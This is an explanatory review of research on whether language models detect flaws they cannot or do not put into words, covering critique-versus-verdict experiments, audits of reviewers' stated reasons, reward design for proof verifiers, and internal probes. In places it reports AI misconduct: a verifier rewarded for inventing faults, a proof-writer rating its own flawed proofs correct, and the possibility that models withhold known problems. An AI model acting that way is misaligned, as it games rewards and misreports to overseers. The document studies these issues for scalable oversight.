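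Saunders and colleagues trained each model jointly to write summaries, predict whether a summary had flaws, write critiques, and judge whether a critique was valid and helpful. If they had trained separate models to judge and to criticise, the judge might simply have had more information. Because the same network did both, they expected any mistake the model "knows about" in one job to be available in the other. This is a weak sense of "know", because information that affects a yes/no score may still be unavailable when the network is writing a sentence.

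A summary counted as flawed if and only if a labeller had written a criticism of it, so every "flawed" label depended on someone having put a flaw into words. Trainee chick sexers, by contrast, learned mostly from verdicts without explanations. The models were also trained on about twice as many labelled summaries (31,000) as critiques (15,000), partly because a sound summary has nothing to criticise.

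In one published example, a model summarised Mike Pompeo's case for a more limited view of human rights and wrote "principals" instead of "principles". It gave its summary a flaw score of 0.51, which is close to undecided. All five of its critiques objected to that word, but two wrongly proposed adding an "l" or an "a". The model then recognised its own bad corrections, rating the two wrong critiques 0.13 and 0.15 for helpfulness and the three correct ones between 0.58 and 0.73.

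Labellers can be wrong about summaries, so Saunders and colleagues added four artificial tasks in which a program can check both the answers and the critiques.

| Task | What the model has to produce | What counts as a critique |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | The sum of two six-digit numbers | A wrong digit, with its correct value |
| 3-SAT | True/false values that satisfy a list of short logical conditions | A condition that the values violate |
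| Alphabetising | A list of words in alphabetical order | A missing or extra word, or two neighbouring words in the wrong order |
| RACE | Answers to multiple-choice questions about a passage | A question with a wrong answer, and the right answer to it |

### Picking the better of two answers

Because guessing earns far more credit on verdicts than on critiques, Saunders and colleagues compared the two by using both to choose between answers. The model writes N answers to the same question, and the researchers measure three things:

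- *G* is the average quality of a single answer.
- *D* is the average quality of the answer that the discriminator considers least likely to be flawed.
- *C* is the average quality of the answer picked with the help of critiques. The model criticises each answer, a human decides whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the answer with the least severe valid criticism wins.

The discriminator–critique gap is D minus C. The main results use N = 2.

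Suppose that half of all answers are correct, and that the two answers in a pair are independent. A quarter of the pairs will then contain two correct answers, a quarter will contain two wrong ones, and half will be mixed. The choice only matters in the mixed pairs. If p is the share of answers that are correct and s is how often the picker chooses correctly in a mixed pair, the share of picked answers that are correct is

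```
accuracy = p² + 2p(1 − p) × s
```

| Picker | Right choice in mixed pairs | Picked answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect picker | 100% | 75% |
| Discriminator | 80% | 65% |
| Critic | 60% | 55% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% |

The gap in this example is 65 − 55 = 10 percentage points. Even a perfect picker can't get above 75%, because a quarter of the pairs contain no correct answer.

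The paper also uses win rates, which measure how often the picked answer beats an ordinary answer from the same model, with ties counting as half a win. When answers are simply right or wrong, the conversion is

```
win rate = (1 + accuracy of picked answers − accuracy of ordinary answers) / 2
```

In the example, the discriminator's win rate is 57.5% and the critic's is 52.5%. The same gap is five points when measured in win rates, so the size of a gap means little unless the scale is given.

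Comparing answers to the same question also prevents a discriminator from scoring well just by learning which questions are hard. That knowledge could help it get many verdicts right on a mixture of questions, but would not help in choosing between two answers to one of them. Mahmud's later test of hardware reviewers likewise uses a correct and a broken circuit for each specification, although the models see only one at a time.

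### What a critic earns by guessing

The critic in the worked example may be naming very few real flaws. In a mixed pair, the human checker should reject any criticism of the correct answer. If the critic also fails to find the flaw in the wrong answer, neither criticism survives, and the choice becomes a coin toss. So a critic that names a real flaw in a share r of flawed answers chooses correctly in this share of mixed pairs:

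```
r + (1 − r)/2 = (1 + r)/2
```

The critic can be right 60% of the time by naming a real flaw in only 20% of flawed answers. To match the discriminator's 80%, it would have to name one in 60% of them. A ten-point gap can therefore correspond to a large shortfall in what the model can tell a person.

The human check gives the critic another advantage over the discriminator, because the model can propose a flaw it has little confidence in and the checker will find out whether it is real. Saunders and colleagues expected this advantage to be small for larger models, since checking a critique is usually much easier than finding one, but they suspected it was behind the negative gaps in their results. They also thought writing out an objection might help a model work out whether an answer was wrong.

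### Where the gap appeared

The discriminator and the critic both picked better answers than chance, except when a model couldn't do the task at all. Which of them did better depended on the task. The gap was positive for summaries and 3-SAT, and negative for addition, RACE and alphabetising.

The negative result on RACE is fairly easy to understand, because the critic only had to pick out a wrongly answered question and give the right answer, which the models could do almost perfectly. Knowing whether there was anything to criticise was harder. On the addition task, naming a wrong digit means working out what it should be, which may reveal an error that a quick yes/no judgment would miss.

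The positive gap on 3-SAT is more puzzling. A violated condition is as easy to state as a wrong digit, so the gap can't be explained by the flaw being inexpressible. The model may have had slight evidence that each of several conditions was violated, enough to doubt the answer but not to identify the violated condition. That would fit the weak-cues explanation, though the experiment didn't test it.

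Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own summaries, which were harder to fault than smaller models' summaries. But their discriminators improved too, and the gap on summaries stayed roughly constant across the five models. The gap may have shrunk with size on most of the artificial tasks, while on RACE it grew. These trends are noisy, and sizes are harder to compare on the artificial tasks because each size of model learned from a different set of answers.

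A constant gap in percentage points could also hide some progress. With N = 2 and answers that are either flawed or not, the gap is

```
D − C = 2p(1 − p) × (discriminator's s − critic's s)
```

Labellers found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries and in more than 30% of the strongest models'. If the answers in each pair were independent, mixed pairs, in which only one answer was criticised, would rise from about 26% of the total to 42%. The same gap in points would then correspond to a difference in skill about two fifths smaller for the strongest models. Answers to the same question tend to be good or bad together, so the effect is probably weaker. Saunders and colleagues also measured quality with ratings out of seven and direct comparisons, for which this formula doesn't hold, and saw no clear trend in the gap.

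### Critiques that helped people anyway

Critiques can help people find flaws even when the gap is positive. In a separate experiment, Saunders and colleagues asked labellers to find as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others also saw eight critiques from the best model. The assisted labellers found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. When the summary came from a model, they found something to criticise in 78% of cases, compared with 54% for those working alone, and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of seven, compared with 5.6.

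Labellers might have been accepting any objection that sounded reasonable. To check this, other labellers wrote misleading summaries with a flaw meant to be hard to find. Labellers working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, and those with critiques found it 45%. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms from assisted labellers to be valid, close to the 73% for unassisted ones. Most of the extra flaws were minor, although assisted labellers also found more serious ones.

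The experiment also shows a weakness in how the gap was measured. The D and C scores on summaries depend on labellers' opinions of which summaries are good, but people working alone missed nearly three quarters of the planted flaws.

### Did the models know more than they wrote?

OpenAI's announcement of the results concluded that the models know about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate". That is a natural reading of a positive gap, but the discriminator could also have done well on summaries without detecting their flaws, in which case it had no unspoken flaw to report. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it may have recognised a labeller's writing style and guessed that this labeller's summaries tend to attract criticism. Although models wrote the answers in the main measurement, they had learned from many labellers and could have been reproducing their styles.

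Labellers' mistakes could also widen the gap. Suppose a critic points out a subtle error and the checker confirms it, so the method picks the other summary. If the labeller who rates the two summaries overlooks the error, that pick may count as a bad one. This affects the discriminator less because it learned to predict which summaries labellers would criticise. For the same reason, it can miss flaws that a critic could describe. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security hole that nobody has discovered. Labels would never mark code as unsafe because of it, but a critic might explain it well enough for a person to confirm it. So even a small gap wouldn't guarantee that a model had reported everything it could.

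Human checking favours the critic, so it can't account for the positive gap on summaries. Letting the model write more critiques didn't close that gap. In one variant, the model wrote eight critiques of each answer and passed on the one it rated most helpful. In another, the human saw all eight. Both methods beat a single critique, and showing all eight worked best, but even this seemed to fall short of the discriminator.

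A further test makes labeller style a less likely explanation. The largest model had to tell honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones, and the same labeller seems to have written both versions in each pair. The model's flaw score identified the honest summary more reliably than its ratings of its own critiques did. Writing more critiques per summary helped, but performance appeared to level off below that of the flaw score. Saunders and colleagues caution that the ratings may have been higher for petty complaints than for serious ones. A person trying to mislead may also write a little differently, which would give the discriminator another cue unrelated to the flaw.

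Jan Leike, one of the paper's authors, has proposed measuring the gap with planted flaws. In an interview on *24*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2023), he described training a model to tell a good answer from a version with a deliberate flaw, then counting how often its critiques mention that flaw. Researchers would know which version was worse without relying on a rating. When Leike (2023) presented planted flaws as a test for oversight methods in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, an audience member objected that a judge might detect that someone had altered the text without detecting the flaw. Leike agreed that removing such cues could be difficult.

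The proposal also assumes that training a discriminator draws out what the model knows. Leike told Filan that it should, because the training can adjust every part of the network. If a single neuron held the answer, each example would ideally rule out half the candidates, so 30 examples could find one neuron among a billion. Leike acknowledged that knowledge in real networks isn't stored so neatly. McAleese and colleagues later found that critics caught about 54% of the planted bugs in the cases where the discriminator was most confidently wrong, and tentatively concluded that discriminator training doesn't extract everything a model knows. If so, D isn't an upper limit on that knowledge, and D minus C can underestimate what a model leaves unsaid.

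The phrase "can't or don't" also covers lack of practice and withholding. Lack of practice is plausible because these models had only imitated human critiques, without the reinforcement learning OpenAI was already using on similar models. In an example from *Critique-RL* (2025), a critic that had completed only the first of two training stages detected an error but gave poor advice on fixing it. Leike raised the possibility of withholding, telling Filan that a large gap might mean an assistant wasn't trying very hard to help.

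Saunders and colleagues list "assuming articulable reasoning" among the limitations of their approach. Critiques can't expose a bad answer if the model can't put the problem into words, and they accept that the gap might stay large even after much more work on assistance. Their results can't show whether their models were already detecting problems they couldn't articulate. On summaries, the models may have been relying on cues that no critique should mention. On 3-SAT, where a program checked every answer, a short sentence could always have expressed the flaw the models failed to name.

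## Audits of the reasons models give for correct verdicts

The 2022 method used verdicts and critiques separately to choose between answers, then compared the results. Several later studies check the critiques themselves. Researchers give a model work with a known fault, keep only the cases where the model correctly calls the work flawed, and check whether its stated reason names that fault. This shows how often someone acting on the reason would fix the right thing, though it can't establish that the reason produced the verdict.

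### A hardware test with matched pairs

The most detailed of these audits is part of RTLReviewBench, Mahmud's November 2026 test of models that review Verilog. The benchmark contains 114 pairs of hardware modules, and in each pair one module passes its simulation test and the other fails. In 97 pairs, the fault is a real mistake that a language model made while writing the circuit, and in the other 17, engineers inserted it by hand. Twelve models reviewed every module.

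Eleven of the twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs. They differed far more on the sound modules. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 2% of these, while GPT-4.1 rejected 59%.

Mahmud audited the explanations for all 1,309 of the models' correct detections. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as judges. They saw the specification, both modules and the output of the failed simulation, but not the reviewer's name. They decided whether each explanation named the real defect, asserted a defect that didn't exist, or was too vague to identify one. Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements. A person then checked the 50 explanations that the judges had labelled as false claims and agreed with the judges on 48.

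In 94% of the detections, the explanation named the real defect. Half of the reviewers appear below.

| Reviewer | Broken modules flagged (of 114) | Flagged with the real defect named | Sound modules rejected (of 114) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 113 | 113 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 110 | 110 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 110 | 107 | 44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 110 | 105 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 112 | 103 | 67 |
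| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 47 | 47 |

Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, flagged 74% of the broken modules but correctly explained only 41% of them. It also wrote all 23 vague explanations. Without Llama, the share of detections with the right reason rises to 97%.

Some of Llama's correct verdicts were probably luck. It rejected 41% of the sound modules, so it might also reject about 41% of the broken ones whose bug it hadn't noticed. The correction for guessing that Carrigan and colleagues applied to radiologists then gives

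```
share detected = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (1 − false alarm rate)
               = (0.74 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41) ≈ 0.55
```

By this estimate, Llama detected about 63 bugs and flagged another 21 by luck. It explained only 47, so it may have detected around 16 bugs that it couldn't explain. The same calculation for GPT-4.1 gives about 109 detected bugs, of which it explained 103.

These estimates are rough because models don't reject sound modules at random. Mahmud found that models misapplied rules of the language, invented requirements that weren't in the specification, or objected to legal syntax. A model with a mistaken rule will reject every module that breaks the rule, buggy or not. In one broken module, a circuit that should have shifted a row of bits along kept eight of them fixed. Gemma 4 rejected the module on the grounds that an output skipped a stage of the circuit.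 The sound module produced its output in the same way, so this objection applied equally to both.

An audit of correct verdicts also leaves out false alarms, which are the harmful errors an over-strict reviewer makes. GPT-4.1 rejected 179 modules and named a real defect in 103 of them, or 58%. Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 98% of its rejections. Half the modules in this test were broken. If only one in ten were broken and the models behaved the same way, GPT-4.1 would name a real defect in about 14% of its rejections and Claude Haiku 5.5 in about 86%. When a reviewer rejects nearly everything, its correct verdicts do not count as knowledge, and a person who relied on GPT-4.1's verdicts would learn very little.

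GPT-4.1's critiques are more useful than its verdicts if someone checks them. If a person discarded the false complaints and tossed a coin when none were left, the critiques would identify the broken module in about 95% of pairs. Its yes/no verdicts, with a coin toss for ties, would identify it in about 70%. For Llama, the figures are 71% and 66%. By this measure, the discriminator–critique gap is negative for both models. However, part of the critiques' advantage comes from the person checking them, and graded scores might do better than yes/no verdicts.

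The 94% may be slightly too high. The judges accepted explanations that only partly identified a defect. Both judges were also among the twelve reviewers, and each rated explanations from its own model family more favourably, by up to 9 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6's case. However, a separate check of 96 accepted explanations found none that described a nonexistent defect.

### Writing the reason before the verdict

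In a further test, Mahmud had the models write their reason and trace the circuit's signals step by step before giving a verdict, instead of giving the verdict first. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, GPT-4.1 mini's from 72% to 84%, and Gemma 4's from 79% to 90%. Most of the improvement came from rejecting fewer sound modules. GPT-4.1 had rejected 59% of them and now rejected 19%. Some models also missed more bugs, with GPT-4.1 mini going from missing 3% to missing 14%. Results changed very little for models that already reasoned at length before answering.

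The new format had changed two things at once, so Mahmud tested them separately on the three models that had gained most. Their average accuracy was:

| | No instruction to trace | Instruction to trace |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | 73.5% | 72.2% |
| Reason first | 81.4% | 86.7% |

The instruction to trace the signals roughly tripled the length of the explanations. It did not change accuracy when the explanation came after the verdict, but raised it by about five points when the explanation came first.

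This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's quick verdict draws on knowledge it can't put into words. The three models' verdicts were more reliable when they gave their reasons first. In 15 of the verdict-first responses, the model's reasoning contradicted its own verdict. All 15 verdicts were correct when the reason came first. Unlike Polanyi's pianist, these models did better when they attended to the details. However, Mahmud counted only the verdicts in this test, so it is unknown whether the reasons also became more accurate.

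Strictness also caused some of the errors. GPT-4.1 judged both modules correctly in 40% of pairs when it saw them separately. When it saw them side by side, it picked the sound one in 62% of pairs, regardless of order. A model that can choose correctly between two modules but rejects both when it sees them separately is applying too strict a threshold. Asking again doesn't help, because the verdicts rarely change. Mahmud had three models judge every module five times, with some randomness in their answers, and they gave the same verdict all five times for more than 90% of modules.

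### Planted errors in pairs of answers

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, audited the reasons that seven models gave for preferring one answer to another. The questions covered medicine, law, mathematics, science, logic and common misconceptions. GPT-4o wrote a flawed version of each correct answer by planting one error: an invented fact, a reversed logical relationship, an overclaim or a missing qualification. Each model wrote a short rationale and then chose the better answer. When the choice was right, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether the rationale identified the planted error. A rationale failed if it only called one answer more accurate, or if it found some other fault.

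Of 700 rationales for correct choices, 622 (89%) passed. Li and colleagues also looked at 245 harder pairs, on which at least one of the seven models had chosen wrongly. On these pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3% for the quality of its rationales and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 44.4%, even though the two chose about equally well on several kinds of error.

That comparison is weak evidence. The 95% intervals run from 50% to 100% for Pro and from 11% to 78% for Flash. Intervals that wide imply tiny samples, and the figures are consistent with five successes out of six for Pro and four out of nine for Flash. Chance alone would produce a difference that large more than a quarter of the time. Li and colleagues call the measure exploratory.

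They also report the share of all pairs for which a model both chooses correctly and gives the right reason, which is more useful to a supervisor. On the harder pairs, when the models chose correctly, GPT-4o-mini's rationales passed 75% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5's passed 86%. But GPT-4o-mini was right so rarely that it gave a correct choice with a correct reason in only 20% of pairs, compared with 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

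Missing qualifications were the hardest errors to audit, because a rationale has to refer to something that isn't in the answer. A human reviewer checked 120 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's decisions and disagreed with ten. In all ten, the reviewer accepted a rationale that the model had rejected, and six of these cases involved omissions. The true pass rates may therefore be somewhat higher than reported. However, the reviewer could see the model's decisions, which may have made agreement more likely.

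### Proofs with more than one flaw

A broken module in Mahmud's test usually has one bug that matters. A long proof can contain several minor errors besides the one that invalidates it, so a reviewer has more ways to reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason.

For *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 model-written proofs for undergraduate and doctoral exam problems. Experts with PhD-level training in mathematics marked the first fatal error in each invalid proof and listed the minor errors separately. Eleven models then judged the proofs and explained their judgments. Kong and colleagues scored each model twice, first on the verdict alone and then on the verdict and rationale together. For the second score, the open model gpt-oss-120b compared the rationale with the experts' notes. Its grades matched those of human experts 96.7% of the time.

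| Model | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected with an adequate rationale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| Average of all 11 models | 57.5% | 45.2% |

On average, about a fifth of the correct rejections lacked an adequate rationale, compared with 6% in the hardware test. The share was a quarter for GPT-5.5 and less than a tenth for Claude Opus 4.8, though Claude Opus 4.8 had rejected far fewer invalid proofs.

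The two audits used different standards, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Mahmud's judges accepted a partial identification of the defect, whereas Kong and colleagues also considered how many of the errors the rationale covered and whether it located them correctly. Models also tend to exaggerate minor issues, which could lead them to correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of these cases it treated something minor, such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation, as a serious error. If it did the same with an invalid proof, its verdict would be correct but its rationale would point to the wrong place.

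Most of the models made the opposite mistake from the hardware reviewers, accepting proofs they should have rejected. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62% of the invalid proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which missed one of 114 hardware bugs, accepted half. The models accepted so many partly because Kong and colleagues dropped proofs that were trivial to judge and kept plausible ones on which a model's repeated verdicts had disagreed. Whether a model is too strict or too lenient evidently depends on the task, so a developer can't measure its bias on one task and apply the same correction to all the others.

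### Rewarding the reason as well as the verdict

In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT using people's ratings of its critiques. It caught more bugs than human reviewers OpenAI paid to do the same work, but it also invented some. People working with it reported fewer imaginary bugs than it did alone.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, explain how training on verdicts alone left a proof checker at the Chinese company DeepSeek free to invent faults too. The checker, or verifier, had to list the problems in a proof and then give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians had already scored the same proofs, and the verifier's reward was

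```
reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|)
```

where *format* is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. Nothing in this formula depends on whether the listed problems exist. Suppose a proof deserves a 0. A verifier that gives it a 0 because of an imaginary gap earns the full reward of 1. A verifier that finds the real gap but considers it minor, and gives the proof 0.5, earns only 0.5.

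To fix this, DeepSeek added a second check, which Shao and colleagues call meta-verification. Mathematicians graded a sample of the verifier's analyses, and DeepSeek used the grades to train another model, the meta-verifier, to assess whether the listed problems are real and whether they justify the score. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade. In the example, if the meta-verifier gives the analysis with the imaginary gap a 0 and the one with the real gap a 1, the first verifier's reward drops to 0 and the second's stays at 0.5.

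After this change, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. This is what one would expect if the model had simply lacked training in critique. But the evidence is limited because both quality figures came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to earn high ratings from that same model. It may partly have learned to raise those ratings without explaining errors better. Mathematicians could settle this by grading analyses from before and after the change without knowing which were which.

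Kong and colleagues tried something similar with a smaller open model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, and directly compared two kinds of training. The model initially rejected 51.6% of invalid proofs. Rewarding only the verdict raised this to 67.3%, and rewarding the rationale as well raised it to 72.1%. Both versions accepted about 66% of the valid proofs, down from 76%. So rewarding reasons seems to have improved the verdicts too, which it hadn't done at DeepSeek. But the test had only 94 proofs, so the difference between the two versions amounts to fewer than five proofs. Kong and colleagues didn't report which version gave better reasons.

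Shao and colleagues found a related problem when a model assessed its own work. DeepSeek had trained a proof-writing model on the verifier's scores for its proofs. When this model wrote and evaluated a proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. It could repair those flaws once the verifier had pointed them out. After DeepSeek made 24% of the reward depend on accurate self-assessment, the model usually identified the real problems in proofs it couldn't complete.

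This improvement doesn't show whether the proof-writer had lacked practice at criticising its own proofs or had been withholding flaws it could already detect.

DeepSeek eventually used the second check to replace human labels. Its verifiers wrote many analyses of each new proof, and further runs of the model checked whether the reported problems were real. A proof received a low score if these checks confirmed the problems reported in enough of the analyses, and full marks if they confirmed none. The remaining proofs went to human experts or were discarded. This procedure supplied all the labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with expert judgment. Like human oversight with critiques, the procedure relies on reported problems being easier to check than to find.

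### Finding the sentence without judging it

In the mammogram experiments, radiologists could sometimes tell that an image was abnormal without knowing where to point. Models that review medical notes often do the reverse, finding the relevant passage without recognizing that it is wrong. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (August 2026) uses pairs of notes that differ only in the sentence that contains the error. The models quoted their evidence for each note before judging it.

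The most common failure was to call both notes erroneous. In these pairs, the models quoted the right sentence from the note that did contain an error 69% and 87% of the time on two English test sets, 70% on a Chinese one and 42% on a Japanese one. Picking a sentence at random would have succeeded between 9% and 28% of the time.

Someone who audited only the correct verdicts would count these cases as successes, because the model judged the erroneous note correctly and quoted the right sentence. The mistake appears only when the model also judges the corrected note to be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the two notes name different bacteria, *Streptococcus pneumoniae* and *Haemophilus influenzae*. A model that always quotes the sentence naming the organism will find every error of this kind without knowing which organism fits the patient. The sentence that names a diagnosis or a treatment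 is an obvious place to look, and the paper acknowledges that this may explain some of the models' success at locating errors.

A critique therefore has to do more than quote a suspicious sentence. Auditors can test a complaint by checking whether it applies equally well to the sound twin. Gemma 4's objection to the hardware module's output would fail this test, as would a bare quotation of the sentence about the bacterium.

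Thirteen of the 15 models judged both notes in a pair correctly less than 25% of the time, the rate expected from tossing a coin for each note. They were also right about both notes less often than expected from their separate success rates on erroneous and correct notes. This makes sense if a model responds mainly to what the two notes have in common, since it will then tend to give both the same verdict.

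The F1 score, a common measure for such models, hides the problem. It combines the share of errors a model catches with the share of the notes it flags that do contain errors. When half the notes contain errors, a model that flags every note gets an F1 of 0.67 without distinguishing the erroneous note from the correct one in any pair. On one English test set, the three models with the highest F1 scores were the three worst at judging pairs.

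Nearly all of these models were open ones with at most 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). GPT-5 mini, the only proprietary model, judged both notes correctly in 42% of pairs on the only test set it was tested on, compared with 24% for the best open model. Medical training helped in four of five comparisons between a general model and a related medical model of similar size. For example, Google's MedGemma 27B judged 23% of pairs correctly, while the general model Gemma 3 27B judged 10% correctly.

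### Checkable faults and model size

In the fields covered by the hardware test and the proof tests, unlike in most work, a wrong answer usually contains a fault that someone can confirm by looking at a small part of it, such as a failing test case or a counterexample to one step. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares models by using such faults. Eight models wrote 352 mathematics questions, answered one another's questions and tried to find errors in the answers. An answer counted as correct unless a critic reported an error that held up under checking. When the models acting as judges disagreed about a reported error, people with advanced degrees in mathematics or computer science decided.

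The models' answers ranged from 16% to 99% correct, but their skill as critics varied much less. Their critiques agreed with the judgment of GPT-5.4, which was treated as the correct one, between 88% and 96% of the time. Weak models were also good at ruling on disputes. When GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o replaced the human adjudicators, the ranking of the eight models hardly changed.

These results are much more favorable than those of Kong and colleagues, although both studies concern mathematics. One reason is probably that Marro and colleagues included answers by weak models, which often contain blatant mistakes, while Kong and colleagues filtered out the proofs that were easy to judge. GPT-5.4 can also be wrong, and it may miss the same mistakes as the critics. Models therefore seem to be good at stating a checkable fault when it is fairly obvious, and much worse when the answer looks convincing.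 Marro and colleagues warn against extending their method to ethics, creative writing or policy, where people may disagree about what counts as a fault. An audit in those areas would have no known defect to compare with the model's reason.

A model's size doesn't reliably predict the quality of its reasons. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, identified the real defect in 97% of the broken modules it flagged, while Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, did so in 56% of those it flagged. GPT-4.1 mini explained as many bugs as GPT-4.1. Letting Claude Haiku 5.5 think longer before answering didn't change its accuracy. Training may matter more, but comparisons between finished products can't establish this because the products differ in too many other ways. The two experiments that changed the training reward, one at DeepSeek and one by Kong and colleagues, suggest that it does, but neither measured the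 reasons independently.

None of these audits tested the strongest models available in late 2026. The newest reviewers in Mahmud's test, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, belong to its budget category. The hardware test would reveal little about a stronger model's reasons, since two of the existing reviewers already explained every bug they flagged. Harder material would be more informative, and Mahmud has set aside 22 pairs for this purpose. The best of the twelve reviewers judged both modules correctly in only 77% of attempts on those pairs. The proofs leave even more room for improvement, because no model both rejected and adequately explained more than 56% of the invalid ones.

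## Evidence from inside the model

When a model gives the wrong reason for a correct verdict, researchers can't tell from its text whether it had any information about the real fault. With an open model, they can look for that information directly, either by trying to predict the correct verdict from the model's internal activity or by changing that activity and asking the model whether it detects anything.

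### How a probe is trained

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, often thousands long, known as activations. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property, such as whether an answer is wrong, from these numbers. To train one, researchers run the model on answers they have already labelled, record the activations at a chosen layer and token, and fit a weight to each number. For a new answer, the probe calculates

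```
s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b
probability that the answer is wrong = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))
```

where each h is an activation, each w is its weight and b is a constant. The model itself doesn't change. A probe has so many weights that it can fit accidents in its training data, so researchers test it on answers it hasn't seen. They usually report its AUC, the same ranking score that the mammogram experiments used for radiologists. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.

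A high AUC means that the activations contain information about correctness, but the model may not use it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe tested only on trials where the model output the wrong value still identified the correct value 74% of the time, 37 times the rate expected from chance. To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change the activations that carry it and see whether the output changes.

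Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used a probe to detect wrong solutions to maths problems. On solutions by Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, the probe's AUC was 0.95. The model's stated confidence hardly differed, averaging 4.87 out of five for correct solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. Removing the probe's signal from the model's activations as it worked changed its accuracy by only a few points. Replacing its activations with ones from a correct solution cut accuracy from 65% to 35%, and using an equal blend of the two cut it to zero. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". That conclusion is too strong, because a change that reduces accuracy to zero has probably broken the model in general, so it is weak evidence about what the signal normally does.

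In another of their tests, the model wrote 12 solutions to each problem and the probe picked the one it rated least likely to be wrong. Its picks were correct for 62% of problems, compared with 56% for random picks, although 88% of the problems had at least one correct solution. A probe that could rank solutions to the same problem with an AUC of 0.95 would have done far better, so this probe had probably learned in part to recognise hard problems. When Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem, the difference in the probe's scores was equivalent to an AUC of only about 0.65, assuming the scores follow bell curves of equal width.

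### Facts that models rank first but never produce

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by comparing answers to the same question. The researchers asked three open models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or whom someone married. Each model generated 1,000 answers per question, and the researchers added the true answer if it hadn't come up. They then measured how often different scoring methods ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one.

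The external methods scored an answer using only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of writing that answer or the probability of "True" when the model was asked whether the answer was correct. The internal method, a probe, did better than every external method on all three models. Its average advantage was 40% in relative terms, as in ranking 70% of pairs correctly rather than 50%. The advantage was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but 14% for Llama 3 8B. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced the true answer once in 1,000 attempts. Some of these cases may be luck, especially if the model kept repeating a few wrong answers.

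A badly set threshold can't explain this gap, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. But the comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions and the external methods were not.

The gap Gekhman and colleagues found is also mainly a generation–verification gap. It would affect a critique that has to supply the correct fact, such as the real author of a book, but a critic could often point out that the named author is wrong without knowing the right one.

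### A model that answers YES 1,200 times

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, traced a verdict from a model's middle layers to its output. Their smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, has 600 million parameters. It read premises and a proposed conclusion, and had to answer YES if the conclusion followed and NO if it didn't. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. Each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change in meaning, such as an added "not" or two swapped phrases.

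The model answered YES every time. Its accuracy was exactly 50%, and readers could not have told from its answers which conclusions were valid.

Villuri and colleagues then trained a probe on the activations. The problems used 30 logical structures, each in 20 subject areas. They trained the probe on 29 structures, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until they had tested it on every structure. The probe reached an AUC of 0.96 and gave the correct verdict 90% of the time. It also scored 0.90 on invalid conclusions made from the same words as valid ones.

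Part of this success came from edited conclusions that sounded implausible by themselves, not from checking logic. A probe given activations from the conclusion alone still reached 0.82. When the edit swapped who did what, which left a natural sentence, this probe fell to 0.59, while the probe with access to the premises reached 0.92. The model must therefore have compared the premises with the conclusion to some extent.

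Next, the researchers looked at the logit margin, the model's score for YES minus its score for NO. With no training, the margin distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89, so most of the information was still present at the model's last step. But a model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero, and all 1,200 margins were above zero, by an average of 4.6 standard deviations.

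Moving the cut-off alone recovered most of the lost accuracy. Counting an answer as YES only if the margin exceeded about 2.93 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Villuri and colleagues again chose the cut-off without using the structure they tested it on.

If the margins for valid and invalid conclusions follow bell curves of equal width, the best accuracy that any cut-off can achieve is

```
accuracy = Φ( Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √2 )
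```

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. This gives 80% for the margin and 90% for the probe, close to what Villuri and colleagues measured. So of the 40 percentage points between the model's answers and the probe's, about 31 came from the cut-off and nine from information that the margin lacked.

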